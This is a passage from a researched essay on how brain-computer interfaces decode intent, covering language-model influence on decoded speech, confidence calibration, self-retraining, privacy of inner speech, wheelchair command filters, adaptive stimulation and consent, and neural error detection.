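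That improvement is a net figure. Zhang and Liu call it a repair when context makes a wrong answer right, and a regression when context makes a right answer wrong. Accuracy rises whenever repairs outnumber regressions, however many regressions there are. The change from "can't" to "can" is a regression, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice it. These effects may not be the same size in implants, which read attempted speech far more accurately, but the change in accuracy is a net figure in any system that adds scores this way.

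Developers can also improve a speech BCI without reading the brain any better. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a system called LightBeam whose developers reduced word errors by changing only the language stage and leaving the neural network fixed. An accuracy figure for a whole system therefore doesn't show how much of the output came from neural evidence, and no single percentage could, because the share changes from word to word. The language model hardly matters when the neural data favour a word by 1,000 to 1, but it nearly always determines the choice when they favour it by 3 to 2. Researchers who store both scores could measure the language model's influence by rerunning a day's sentences with α at zero and counting the words that change.

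The context can be wrong. In one of Zhang and Liu's tests, a language model raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points when it received the true preceding words. When it received the decoder's own guesses instead, it raised accuracy by 1.25 points at a low weight and slightly lowered it at a higher weight. The man at UC Davis has a much better decoder, so his recent sentences are mostly accurate context. But if "I can come on Friday" goes uncorrected, the language model will score his next sentence as if it followed something he actually said.

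### Nearly two years of use at home

Over the study, the man communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He wrote emails and reports, joined video calls, kept a full-time job and talked with his family. He preferred the BCI to his earlier options, which included typing about six words per minute with a head-controlled mouse.

He rated each sentence as "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". Of the sentences, 53.3% needed no editing, he corrected 12.9%, and another 26.1% counted as mostly correct, which gives the headline figure of 92% at least mostly correct. He told the researchers that "mostly correct" required about two-thirds of the words to be right. One sentence that met this standard was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". "I can come on Friday" would also meet it if he had meant, say, "I can't come on Friday", because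 four of the five words are right. The scale measures how many words are right, so a sentence rated mostly correct can still badly mislead a listener.

Nobody could independently check the user's ratings of the decoded sentences, but he had a reason to be careful, because the researchers had told him that marking wrong sentences as correct could make the decoder worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button on fewer than 1% of sentences.

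When the participant fell asleep with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech and produced nonsense sentences, although he was not trying to speak. The researchers found 3,714 outputs from times when he was apparently tired or asleep, based on the eye tracker finding no gaze for at least two minutes. This crude test does not separate sleep from drowsiness, but the sleeping cases show that the system can build a sentence from brain activity that carries no message.

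To correct an error, the man could use his gaze to open a screen that listed other candidate sentences from the decoder. If none was right, he could select a single word and see replacements from ModernBERT, a language model that suggests words to fit the surrounding text. He could also add or delete words, or type on an on-screen keyboard. Peracha and colleagues redesigned this screen twice. The average time he spent on a correction rose from 19 seconds to 34 and then 62, while the share of sentences he ended up marking as fully correct went from 40% to 41% and then 59%.

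These tools help least with unusual words, because a list of words that suit the context tends to leave out surprising ones. That may be why he marked 76% of sentences as fully correct when he typed a replacement, compared with 65% when he used the other editing options. In written answers that Card and colleagues published with the study, he blamed most of the completely incorrect sentences on "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". He added that the decoder did worse on very short sentences, which give a language model little context.

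A newer approach produces sound without first turning the signal into text. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes UC Davis research from November in which decoders translated a man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech, and a trained singer with ALS sang a scale. In a reanalysis of the data, word intelligibility reached 94%, though outside experts said the method still needed real-time tests. A decoder that outputs sound does not have to choose words from a vocabulary, so it can leave the listener to work out an unclear one. If the "t" in "can't" came out faintly, the listener could ask about it, whereas the text system would have already chosen "can" or "can't".

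### Confidence that does not match accuracy

In the Friday example, the system puts "can" at 73%. That number is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 73% of the outputs it rates at 73% are right. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025) reports that current combinations of neural decoders and language models are poorly calibrated, and that their confidence does not reliably separate right outputs from wrong ones.

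*Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports an experiment that changed the neural decoder's probabilities but kept its top choice the same. Better-calibrated probabilities substantially improved the combined system, because the language model uses all of the decoder's probabilities, not just its top choice. Suppose the man does try to say "can" this time, and the decoder misreads it as "can't". If the decoder gives odds of 3 to 2 for "can't", the language model, which favors "can" by 4 to 1, corrects the error. If the decoder gives odds of 19 to 1 on the same evidence, the final odds are 19 to 4 for "can't", or 83%, and the error stays. The experiment used the right answers to adjust the probabilities, so it shows the benefit of better calibration but not how to achieve it.

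In *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace some of the overconfidence to how engineers train these decoders. The training data include the phonemes in each sentence but not when the person attempted each one. The usual training method, connectionist temporal classification, infers the timing during training, and Huang and colleagues found that it relies on overconfident predictions to do so. When they estimated the timing first and then trained the decoder to classify the sounds, its confidence became much more reliable without any loss of accuracy. Card and colleagues trained both of their speech decoders with the usual method.

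Adding a language model can create false confidence even when the neural decoder's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Zhang and Liu describe a case in which the correct answer started in 40th place. Context moved it up to seventh but also pushed one wrong answer far ahead of another. The odds between the top two candidates, both wrong, went from almost even to about 34 to 1. Across their English recordings, answers that had started below 20th place made up 46.6% of the errors that remained after the system used context. For candidates that started between 21st and 50th place, higher final confidence meant a correction was less likely.

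Recalibrating the final confidence score can't fix this, because it leaves the outputs in the same order. Zhang and Liu recommend keeping the neural score and the context score separate. When a short list of candidates had to contain the right answer 92% of the time, their system could offer one for 56.7% of the recorded moments using only the final margin, and for 74.5% using both scores. Separate scores would also show that the neural data and the language model support different words in the case of "can" and "can't", which the combined 73% hides.

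### When a chatbot writes the reply

In all these systems, the language model works on a sentence that the user tried to say, but a chatbot can write the reply itself and leave the user to choose. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, controls a computer cursor through a Neuralink brain implant. In 2025 Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that Smith had used xAI's chatbot Grok to draft replies in conversation. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked a draft that suggested a bouquet of carrots.

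If a chatbot offers four drafts, the user's choice conveys at most two bits of information, enough to tell four options apart, whether the chosen draft is three words long or fifty. The chatbot supplies the rest from the conversation and from whatever it has stored about the user, so by this measure very little of the sentence comes from the user.

But Smith could read the joke and reject it before sending. A man who doesn't notice that "can't" has become "can" sends a message he would have rejected. So a drafted reply may contain less of the user's own wording but better reflect what he was willing to say. That may or may not be enough to make it his speech, a question of ownership that the philosophers Hannah Maslen and Stephen Rainey have examined for speech neuroprostheses.

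A user's approval of a sentence is weaker evidence of what they meant when correcting it or writing another is slow. The man at UC Davis spent about a minute correcting a sentence, and he often let small errors stand. A ready-made reply needs only one selection, so a user might accept a draft that is merely good enough while the other person waits. A record of the user's choices would not show this, because it doesn't include the reply they would have written themselves. Researchers could check by sometimes asking users to write their own reply before the drafts appear and comparing it with the draft they pick.

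### Training the decoder on its own corrected output

Signal drift affects speech decoders as well as cursor decoders, and retraining on prompted sentences interrupts conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model's corrected sentences as labels to retrain a decoder for a participant who wrote by imagining handwriting. The decoder trained on each corrected sentence as if he had certainly meant it. Accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days.

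The method works because the language model contributes information that the decoder lacks. Suppose drift makes the decoder read an attempted "l" as an "i", so that "will" comes out as "wiil". The language model restores "will", and training then links the new neural pattern to the letter "l". Afterwards, the decoder can recognise the letter even in an unfamiliar name that the language model could not have corrected. The decoder adapts to the drift as long as most corrections are right and the wrong ones do not consistently push it toward the same error.

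A consistent mistake has the opposite effect. If "can't" keeps coming out as "can" and the system trains on the result, the decoder learns from recordings labelled as having no "t" even though the man attempted one. If a few such examples reduce the neural odds for "can't" from 3:2 to even, the probability of "can" rises from 73% to 80%, and the next wrong label becomes more likely. Sentences such as "I can't believe it" counteract this, because the language model would favour "can't" and the label would be correct. The outcome depends on which kind of sentence the user says more often. Wilson and colleagues' cursor method carries a similar risk.

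The UC Davis system trains its decoder in the background on sentences that the user has confirmed as correct, so a reversed sentence becomes a label only if he misses the error or presses the wrong button. Each training batch also mixes recordings from the current day with recordings from three earlier days, which limits the effect of a few bad labels. The software sets aside about a third of new sentences as a test and keeps an update only if performance on them improves. This test catches updates that make the decoder generally worse, but it would miss a consistent labelling mistake. The test sentences are labelled the same way, so a decoder that had learned to ignore the "t" would score better on them.

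Background training can also fail because of software bugs. Card and colleagues fixed a major bug in their background training code on day 412, and accuracy in daily use rose at once. Some systems avoid the problem by not retraining. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023) describes a participant with ALS who operated computer applications through electrodes on the surface of the brain. The decoder kept a median accuracy of about 91% for three months without retraining, but it only had to distinguish six commands.

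Even honest ratings leave a gap in the training data. Sentences that the man marks as incorrect, or gives up on correcting, are not used as labels. The decoder is therefore trained least on the words it misreads most, which by his account include the ones he chose most carefully. At the start of a day he can add up to 20 prompted sentences, which have reliable labels but were written by someone else.

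## Which of a user's intentions should the system follow?

A decoder can reproduce its training labels perfectly and still follow the wrong intention, because people usually have several at once. Suppose the man who wants his pill box keeps sleeping tablets in it. This morning he told the system not to fetch the box twice in one evening. At nine o'clock, he has already taken his tablet but forgotten about it, and he plans to be awake at ten, when his daughter phones. He tries to reach for the box, and the noisy signal yields a command that points too far left, towards the mug.

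| What the system follows | What the arm does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The motor command at this instant | Heads for the mug | Noise counts as a wish |
| The goal behind the command | Fetches the box | He takes a second tablet |
| His plan for later | Leaves the box alone | He may have given up the plan, or never told the system about it |
| What he would endorse on seeing the result | Fetches the box only if he would be glad of it | Nobody knows his verdict until the arm has moved |
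| The instruction he gave in advance | Refuses | He may have a new reason, such as having dropped the first tablet on the floor |

Philosophers call a plan to act later a distal intention, and an intention to act now a proximal one. Electrodes in the motor cortex can supply evidence about the command and, with some inference, about the goal. They pick up nothing about the phone call or the man's morning instruction, so even with a better decoder, the system would have to get that information from a calendar or from the man himself.

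Following the goal is a sensible default for reaching, and some engineers now build systems that do this. *NI-ACT* (2026) describes a system that reads a brief window of activity from the motor areas once per task. A learned robot policy then carries out the grasp, using vision and data on the robot's position. Activity in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, carried the goal more strongly than activity in the primary motor cortex, even before the movement began. This design spares the user from steering, but his commands can no longer show that he has changed his mind unless the system reads his goal again. Outside a laboratory, people also prepare reaches that they never make, so the system could act on a goal that the user did not mean to pursue.

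### Sentences that do not exist yet

In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) base their account of speech BCIs on a difference between reaching for an object and speaking. A pill box is already on the table when someone reaches for it, but a sentence often has no exact wording until the speaker says it.

A device that turns neural activity into speech can be accurate in two senses. It is technically accurate if each stage faithfully represents the one before it, from neural activity to the recording, to the movements of lips and tongue, to sound. It is semantically accurate if its speech matches what the user wanted to say. Technical accuracy doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy, partly because a language model adds to or changes the content of the signal.

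Judging semantic accuracy also requires an intention to compare the output with, and that intention is often vague. People start talking with what Maslen and Rainey call "hazy" intentions, such as an intention to agree or to dispute a point, and find the words as they speak. Sometimes their own choice of word surprises them. Intentions to move tend to be clearer. Someone who wants to cross a room in a wheelchair can tell whether they have arrived, and may not care which path the chair took.

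Maslen and Rainey therefore conclude that movement devices and speech devices should give users different kinds of control. For movement, the choice of goal matters most, and the machine can handle much of the rest. For speech, users need control over the process, because nobody can command a sentence without forming it and because people care how they phrase things. Maslen and Rainey accept that this sacrifices some of the efficiency of automation.

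The difference is a matter of degree, as they acknowledge. A man asking for water may not care how the request is worded. But a participant in the study by Javdani and colleagues resisted the robot's way of reaching an object, even when the researchers had given it the right goal.

Maslen and Rainey also want users to have a "go" signal, which controls whether any speech is produced, and a veto that stops speech partway. Predictive texting has something like both, since the writer sees a draft and must press send. Maslen and Rainey expected continuous speech to have no drafting stage, but the UC Davis text decoder does have one, because the sentence appears on a screen before the user chooses to have it read aloud. Decoders that turn brain signals directly into sound would have no such stage, so the listener would hear the first words before the user could veto the rest.

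A sceptic might argue that if the speaker had no finished sentence in mind, there may be no fact about what she meant to say, and so nothing for a decoder to get right or wrong. Maslen and Rainey cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers for this doubt and accept much of it. But they point out that people are aware of their own hazy intentions, so a speaker can know that she means to disagree before she knows how.

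That reply is enough to deal with the worst decoding errors. The man who tries to say "I can't come on Friday" may have no fixed wording in mind, but he does mean to refuse. The lack of fixed wording can excuse a paraphrase such as "Friday's no good for me", but not a sentence that reverses his meaning, such as "I can come on Friday".

In less clear-cut cases, Maslen and Rainey ask whether a sentence is the user's own rather than whether it is a match. It is hers if, on reflection and knowing that the device helped to shape it, she would endorse it as fitting her lasting values, desires and beliefs, or could give other reasons for standing by it. Even a word-perfect output may therefore not be hers, for example when the device voices an intrusive thought. A sentence that the software largely predicted can still be hers, much as people say "you took the words out of my mouth".

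Owning a sentence is also different from being responsible for it. A user who knows that her device sometimes makes mistakes may be to blame for letting it produce a hurtful remark, but not for what the remark said.

The weak point is that people partly learn what they think by hearing themselves talk. A user could come to endorse an opinion the device suggested because she heard it in her own voice. To guard against this, Maslen and Rainey's test requires the user to bear the device's influence in mind. But she can do so only if she can find out which words the language model supplied, and she can't tell that from the finished sentence.

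### Considering a move and making it

Hazy intentions cause problems when a BCI decodes speech, because the user has decided to say something but not what to say. Mehta uses the term "contemplation conundrum" for a different problem, in which the BCI carries out a movement the user was only considering.

Mehta's main example is chess as played by Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who moves a computer cursor with his brain signals. Suppose he considers moving a pawn to d4 and decides on d3, but imagining the d4 move produces a strong enough signal first, and the pawn goes to d4. The move is voluntary, because he was playing willingly and produced the imagery himself. But it is unintentional under the theories of John Searle and Alfred Mele, which require an intentional action to match what the person intended, and he intended d3.

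Mehta claims that no known neural marker separates imagining a movement from intending one. An engineer might still propose a higher threshold, since a real intention should produce a stronger signal than idle consideration. Mehta replies that the vividness of imagery varies greatly between people, that people with aphantasia cannot voluntarily form mental pictures at all, and that a higher threshold would require long and tiring training.

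This may not all apply to existing implants, because many users attempt movements instead of imagining them. Card and colleagues' participant did so at first. The two people with spinal cord injuries in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025) steered a cursor by trying to move a thumb or an index finger.

Trying to move and imagining a movement produce overlapping but distinct brain activity. *Shared neural representation between motor execution and kinesthetic imagery* reports brain scans of ten healthy people who tapped one of four fingers or imagined doing so. Decoders trained on one condition and tested on the other picked the right finger about 33% of the time, and about 37% in a second group of 14 people, compared with 25% for guessing. A meta-analysis, *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory*, found that brain activity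 during imagined movement has more in common with holding something in mind than with moving. Brain scans are much coarser than implant recordings, so neither result shows how well an implanted decoder could distinguish trying from imagining.

Two months after Mehta's paper, a study of speech did show it. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. They attempted to say seven short words and also said them silently in their heads, with the two kinds of trial mixed at random so that signal drift could not create a false difference. For each word, the inner version looked like a fainter copy of the attempted one. But the researchers also averaged the activity over all attempted words, did the same for all inner words, and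 took the direction from one average to the other:

motor-intent direction = (attempted average − inner average) ÷ length of that difference

Removing this component from the data made decoders significantly worse at telling attempted speech from inner speech, though they still recognised the words about as well as before. The component was present even in a man who can move only his eyes and whose attempted and inner speech look the same to an observer.

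So Mehta's claim that there is no marker is too strong, at least for speech. A decoder that responds only to attempts would ignore much contemplation. The experiment didn't test the difference between considering and choosing, since the participants were told on each trial what to do. In a system that runs on imagery alone, d3 and d4 are both imagined, so the conundrum remains.

How much harm this does in practice depends on the kind of control. If the player steers a cursor, a passing thought of d4 nudges the cursor off course, and he can bring it back before he clicks. If the system decodes his goal once and then plays the move, the same thought could make him lose the game.

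### Keeping inner speech private

The overlap that Kunz and colleagues found could make speech BCIs easier to use. The three participants who tried real-time decoding of whole sentences from inner speech preferred it because it took less physical effort and looked more neutral. The system still made frequent errors, getting 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, depending on the person, and 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

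A decoder might also pick up words nobody meant to say. Decoders trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech in all three participants. Decoding the seven words from one participant's electrodes was 92% accurate when she only listened to them, compared with 80% when she tried to say them aloud.

Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech they had not asked for. A woman with ALS memorised a row of three arrows and afterwards moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, the speech area of her motor cortex carried information about all three arrows. The decoder detected no such information when she had a single arrow to remember or a drawn line to copy, which suggests that she had been silently rehearsing something like "up, right, up". The signal was stronger when the researchers told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to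 picture them.

In a second test, two participants counted shapes of a certain colour in a crowded grid. The researchers ran the recordings through an inner-speech decoder that could output only the numbers one to twenty and treated each number separately, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers still rose during a trial.

The researchers did not decode an intelligible train of thought when they gave the same two people open-ended prompts such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie". For one of them, the man whose home use Card and colleagues describe, the decoder produced about 22 words per prompt, compared with about six when the prompt was to clear his mind. Most of the output was gibberish, and the researchers withheld it because they could not tell whether it reflected his thoughts. A count or a silently rehearsed list is much easier to decode,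 though it could also be something private, such as a PIN.

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, called the prospect "unsettling" in a report by Michigan Public (2025) and said that protections for mental privacy lag behind the technology. Kunz and colleagues tested two such protections, which suit different users.

For people who attempt to speak, Kunz and colleagues retrained the decoder with examples of inner speech labelled as silence. In tests on recorded data, the retrained decoder output silence during inner speech and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. No one has yet shown this working in real time. The researchers also note that an earlier attempted-speech decoder already had high specificity without the extra training, so leakage may be less of a problem in current devices than the overlap between inner and attempted speech signals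 suggests.

People who prefer inner speech can't use that protection, because it would block the speech they want decoded. For them the researchers tried a mental password, which kept the system locked until the user silently said "chittychittybangbang", a phrase chosen because it rarely comes up. One participant tested it on 40 sentences, each with and without the phrase, and the lock worked in 79 of 80 trials. Once unlocked, the decoder still got 43% of words wrong, even with only 50 words to choose from.

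Only 40 of the trials behind the 98.75% success rate checked whether the lock stayed shut. Even a perfect score on 40 trials would be compatible with a false-opening rate of about 7%, and a person has far more than 40 private thoughts in a day. A longer test, with the system left running while the user reads or daydreams, would give a much better estimate of that rate.

A password supplies the "go" signal that Maslen and Rainey asked for, but it can't check the words that follow. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines a BCI user listening to a long conference talk. In one version, the thought "when will this end?" comes to him unbidden. In another, he thinks it deliberately, in frustration, but doesn't intend to say it. In both, the device says it aloud. A password lock would prevent this while he listens. But if he unlocked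 the device to ask the speaker a polite question and the same thought crossed his mind halfway through, the audience might still hear it.

### A wheelchair that refuses a command

So far the system has had to work out what the user intends. But a wheelchair that won't drive into a wall may be blocking a movement the user does intend.

Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007), in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, built a filter for a chair with three commands, left, right and forward. A scalp-signal decoder gave each command a probability. A laser scanner looked for openings wide enough for the chair, and from these the software computed a second set of probabilities. It then multiplied the two:

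P(command) = P from the brain signal × P from the surroundings

Suppose there is a wall on the right and open space ahead and to the left. Based on these surroundings, the system assigns "right" a prior probability of 0, and "forward" and "left" 0.5 each. If the decoder reads the brain signal as 90% "right", 7% "forward" and 3% "left", multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0 for "right", 0.035 for "forward" and 0.015 for "left". The chair goes forward, and would do so even if the decoder were 99.9% sure of "right". No evidence can overcome a prior of zero, whereas enough evidence for the pill box can overcome a prior that only favours the mug.

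Two able-bodied volunteers drove a simulated wheelchair for five days, saying aloud which way they meant to go. The filter helped most when the decoder performed badly. On days two to four, one volunteer reached the target within four minutes more often with the filter than without it. On day five, the same volunteer succeeded in every session without the filter and in 60% of sessions with it.

Vanacker and colleagues had assumed that the user always wants to move smoothly forward. They also switched the filter on and off without telling the volunteers. When it was off, the volunteers learned to turn around in a corridor if they ended up facing the wrong way. When one of them tried this with the filter on, the software blocked many of the commands. The researchers say the filter was then working against the user's intention. They propose a model that adapts to the user's habits, or a way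 to reduce the filter's influence when the user is driving well.

The zero covers two different reasons for refusing a turn towards a wall. One is that the user probably didn't mean it, which is a guess about intent and should yield to evidence, such as the same command repeated for ten seconds. The other is that the turn would hurt someone even if the user did mean it, and more evidence of intent doesn't resolve that safety concern. Hitting a corridor wall at low speed is hardly dangerous enough to justify an absolute ban, and people sometimes want to get close to things, for instance to push a door open with the footrest or to pull up to a table.

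The same zero probability could also enforce somebody else's wishes. A care home might not want residents near the lift, or a relative might want the chair to stay indoors after dark. An engineer could add either rule to the probabilities from the surroundings, and to the user it would look like another decoding error. It would be more honest to keep such rules out of the estimate of intent and tell the user that the chair decoded his command correctly but is refusing it. He could then argue with whoever made the rule. He could also set some limits himself, so that a refusal would follow his own earlier instruction.

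### Stimulation without a command

A wheelchair user issues commands, but an adaptive (or closed-loop) brain stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response, without a command from anyone. The consent the patient gave before surgery is the clearest expression of what she wants.

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, imagine a patient, X, who has an implant for depression. She knows that it uses self-learning software and will adjust itself. Her doctors have told her that it will steady her mood by acting on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. Some months later, the implant detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her dopamine reward circuits instead. The episode passes, but X feels a drug-like euphoria, becomes impulsive and has less control over herself.

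If the system's job is to follow X's goal, it has done well, because she wanted to avoid depression. Asking whether she endorses the result is no safer, because she might say yes while euphoric, and the stimulation has altered the state of mind in which she judges. Her opinion a week later would be more reliable, but it would come too late to guide the device. The remaining option is to follow the agreement she made in advance, which covered the method as well as the aim.

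X's agreement to an adaptive device does not extend to every intervention the device might make. Tesink and colleagues support this with a medical comparison. A patient agrees to the removal of an ovarian cyst. During the operation, the surgeon notices spots nearby that might be a sign of a disease that isn't life-threatening, and performs a further procedure that her consent to the first doesn't cover.

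Their larger argument depends on whether the device is a moral agent, since usually only agents can infringe rights. They use a broad definition of agency, which a system can meet without being conscious if it acts autonomously, interactively and adaptively, and they acknowledge that many philosophers reject this definition. The euphoria can infringe X's rights over her own mind if the device is an agent separate from her, but if the device has become part of her own agency, the euphoria infringes them no more than a memory that pops into her head. One reason to doubt the second view is that it would give X the least protection from the device most deeply involved in her thinking. Whatever the device's moral status, her doctors could check its records to see whether the stimulation went beyond what she agreed to.

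Tesink and colleagues think that having the device ask a doctor before trying something new would often be too slow, for example when a seizure is seconds away. Engineers could avoid this delay by instead making the device unable to stimulate any circuit that X hadn't agreed to. Some episodes would then go untreated, and X could decide beforehand whether to accept that. A limit on location wouldn't be enough by itself, because stimulating an agreed circuit can also have unexpected effects. When consenting, she would also need to specify which changes in mood or self-control she would not accept, even if they kept the depression away.

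## How can a mismatch between decoded and real intent be detected?

When the arm heads for the mug and the man wants his pill box, he can see the mistake. If he can say "stop", that may be enough. But some users can communicate only through the BCI. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (2020) points out that an "undo" command sent through the BCI goes through the same imperfect decoder that made the mistake. Reserving a mental command for "undo" also leaves fewer for everything else. Engineers have therefore looked for a way to detect mistakes from the user's neural response to seeing them, without any command.

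### The neural response to a mistake

Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, describe the basic loop. The decoder misreads the user's intention, and the device acts on the misreading. When the user sees the wrong result, their neural activity changes, and a second classifier can detect that change in the same recording. Researchers call this activity an error signal, or an error-related potential when they record it from the scalp. The software can then block the command, reverse it, or adjust the decoder to make the same mistake less likely. Zander's hidden cursor control used a related response, which depended on whether each move had matched the participant's expectations.

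Different mistakes evoke different neural responses. In *Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans*, Milekovic, Ball and colleagues (2013) studied four people who had electrodes on the surface of the brain because of epilepsy. The participants used a joystick to steer a spaceship past falling blocks. Hitting a block was an outcome error, meaning a failure to reach the goal. At random moments, the ship moved opposite to the joystick for half a second. This was an execution error, meaning a movement that differs from the one the person commanded. Classifiers detected both kinds of error in the recordings, with a timing accuracy of 300 to 400 milliseconds. For the man at the table, the arm veering left would be an execution error, and the hand closing on the mug would be an outcome error.

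In this experiment, the joystick's position showed what the player had commanded, so the researchers knew exactly when the ship did not follow the command. BCI studies lack this advantage.

### Undoing or preventing a wrong selection

Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2017), in *Augmenting intracortical brain-machine interface with neurally driven error detectors*, looked for neural signals of outcome errors in the motor areas where surgeons already place BCI electrodes. Two monkeys did a task that resembled typing. One square in a grid of 36 to 64 turned green, and the monkey had to use its neural activity to move a cursor to that square and hold it there. The researchers made the task hard enough that the monkeys failed about one trial in five.

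Many neurons fired differently on failed trials. The error detector reduced the firing rates from all the electrodes to five patterns that captured most of the difference between failure and success, then used a linear classifier to classify each trial as a failure or a success. At the moment of selection, it was right on 83% of trials for one monkey and 85% for the other. With another 400 milliseconds of data, it was right on 97% and 94%.

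Waiting until after the selection makes the detector more accurate, but by then the wrong key has been entered. Even-Chen and colleagues built a system for each side of this trade-off. The first waited 400 milliseconds after a selection and deleted it if the classifier detected an error. The second acted just before the selection, adding 50 milliseconds to the required hold so that the monkey could move off a wrong square. After a false alarm, the monkey has to repeat the whole selection in the first system but only hold for the extra 50 milliseconds in the second.

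The researchers measured the benefit as a bit rate, which counts correct selections and subtracts wrong ones because each mistake needs a deletion. Automatic deletion raised the bit rate by 20% in one monkey and 32% in the other, and prevention raised it by 24% and 23%. The researchers had chosen the decoder for these tests because it made mistakes. With a better decoder, tested in one monkey, prevention raised the bit rate by 8% on a grid of 36 squares and 18% on a harder grid of 49.

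The gain shrinks as the decoder improves, and a short calculation based on their formula shows why:

net selections = s·p − f·(1 − q)

Here s is the number of correct selections, f is the number of wrong ones, p is the share of correct selections that the detector leaves alone, and q is the share of wrong ones that it deletes. Without a detector, the net is s − f. Suppose p and q are both 96%. If a user makes 80 correct selections and 20 wrong ones, automatic deletion raises the net from 60 to 76. If the user makes 95 correct and 5 wrong, the net rises only from 90 to 91.

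Waiting for the detector reduces its benefit. If each selection takes two seconds and the detector adds 0.4 seconds every time, the error-prone user goes from 18 net selections a minute to 19, while the accurate user drops from 27 to about 23. In their main comparison, Even-Chen and colleagues gave the monkeys a 0.4-second pause with or without the detector, so the delay didn't affect the result. They argue that people often pause between letters anyway.

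A classifier that separates failed trials from successful ones may be detecting something other than the monkey's recognition of failure, such as its expectation of a drink. The researchers therefore gave a reward on every trial in one control experiment and removed the sound feedback in another, and detection stayed as good as before. When they also stopped the target from changing colour as the cursor held it, detection was still 92% accurate. They could not completely rule out a difference in the movements the monkeys intended.

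People seem to have a similar signal. In a 2018 follow-up, *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Even-Chen and colleagues studied two people with implants. Activity in the participants' motor cortex changed when an error occurred, according to a summary from EMBS, an engineering society.

### Stopping a movement that has gone wrong

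Deleting a wrong letter fully corrects the error, but a robotic arm can't undo knocking over a mug. A detector for movement errors therefore has to work while the error is happening.

Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues (2023), in *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups*, tested error detection with virtual fingers on a screen. Two monkeys took part, but only one was available for the real-time tests, which lasted two days. It moved its virtual index finger and a group of the other three fingers to separate targets. The researchers first checked that motor cortex activity carried information about the distance from finger to target, beyond what position and speed could explain. This information appeared 200 to 250 milliseconds after the distance changed, about the time the monkey might need to see and process the change.

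The detector examined 200 milliseconds of neural activity at a time. Its training examples were stretches in which a finger had moved consistently away from the target or consistently towards it. Wallace and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that fewer than 5% of correct movements would trigger a false alarm. At that setting, the detector caught 28.1% of wrong movements on average, with a range of about 6% to 57% depending on the day, the finger and the direction it was bending.

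When the alarm went off, the software stopped the finger for 200 milliseconds, then ignored further alarms for 400 milliseconds so that a run of them couldn't freeze the finger. The group of three fingers spent 30% less time wandering in and out of its target on the first day and 23% less on the second. Total time per trial also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

A detector that misses almost three-quarters of errors can still help in this way because a false alarm only pauses the finger for a fifth of a second. Reversing the movement would correct a real error faster, but after a false alarm it would move the finger away from where the monkey wanted it.

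### How often is an alarm right?

The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of correct movements that set off the alarm, not the share of alarms that are wrong. The number of false alarms therefore depends on how many correct movements there are. The table takes 1,000 movement segments and applies the average catch rate that Wallace and colleagues report and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | 20% of segments wrong | 5% of segments wrong |
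|---|---|---|
| Wrong segments | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong segments that set off the alarm | 56 | 14 |
| Correct segments | 800 | 950 |
| Correct segments that set off the alarm | 40 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 58% | 23% |

Both columns use the same detector, but with the better decoder, more than three-quarters of its alarms interrupt a movement that was going well.

The odds rule used to update the copilot's belief about the pill box gives the same result. An alarm multiplies the odds of an error by 28.1 ÷ 5, or about 5.6, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1.4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 0.3 to 1. For 90% of alarms to be right when only 5% of segments are wrong, the multiplier would have to be 171. At the same catch rate, that would require a false alarm rate of about one in 600 correct segments.

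Engineers could instead require two alarms before acting. If the two were independent, the multiplier would be about 32, and 62% of the double alarms would be right even with the better decoder. But the detector would catch only 8% of errors, and it would react later. Two alarms in quick succession wouldn't be independent, because they would use much of the same neural data.

Papers define "false positive rate" differently, so it is important to check which definition a paper uses. Wallace and colleagues use it for the share of correct movements that set off the alarm, while Milekovic and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false. In the right-hand column of the table, the first would be 5% and the second 77%.

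Whether a 23% chance of a real error justifies a response depends on the response. It may be high enough for a brief pause before the arm pours hot tea, but far too low for deleting a sentence. Some systems could ask the user to confirm, but that has its own drawbacks.

### Changes before the cursor strays

*Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026) tested continuous error detection in four men with spinal cord injuries and electrodes in the motor cortex. One had received his implant nearly ten years earlier. Each participant moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets.

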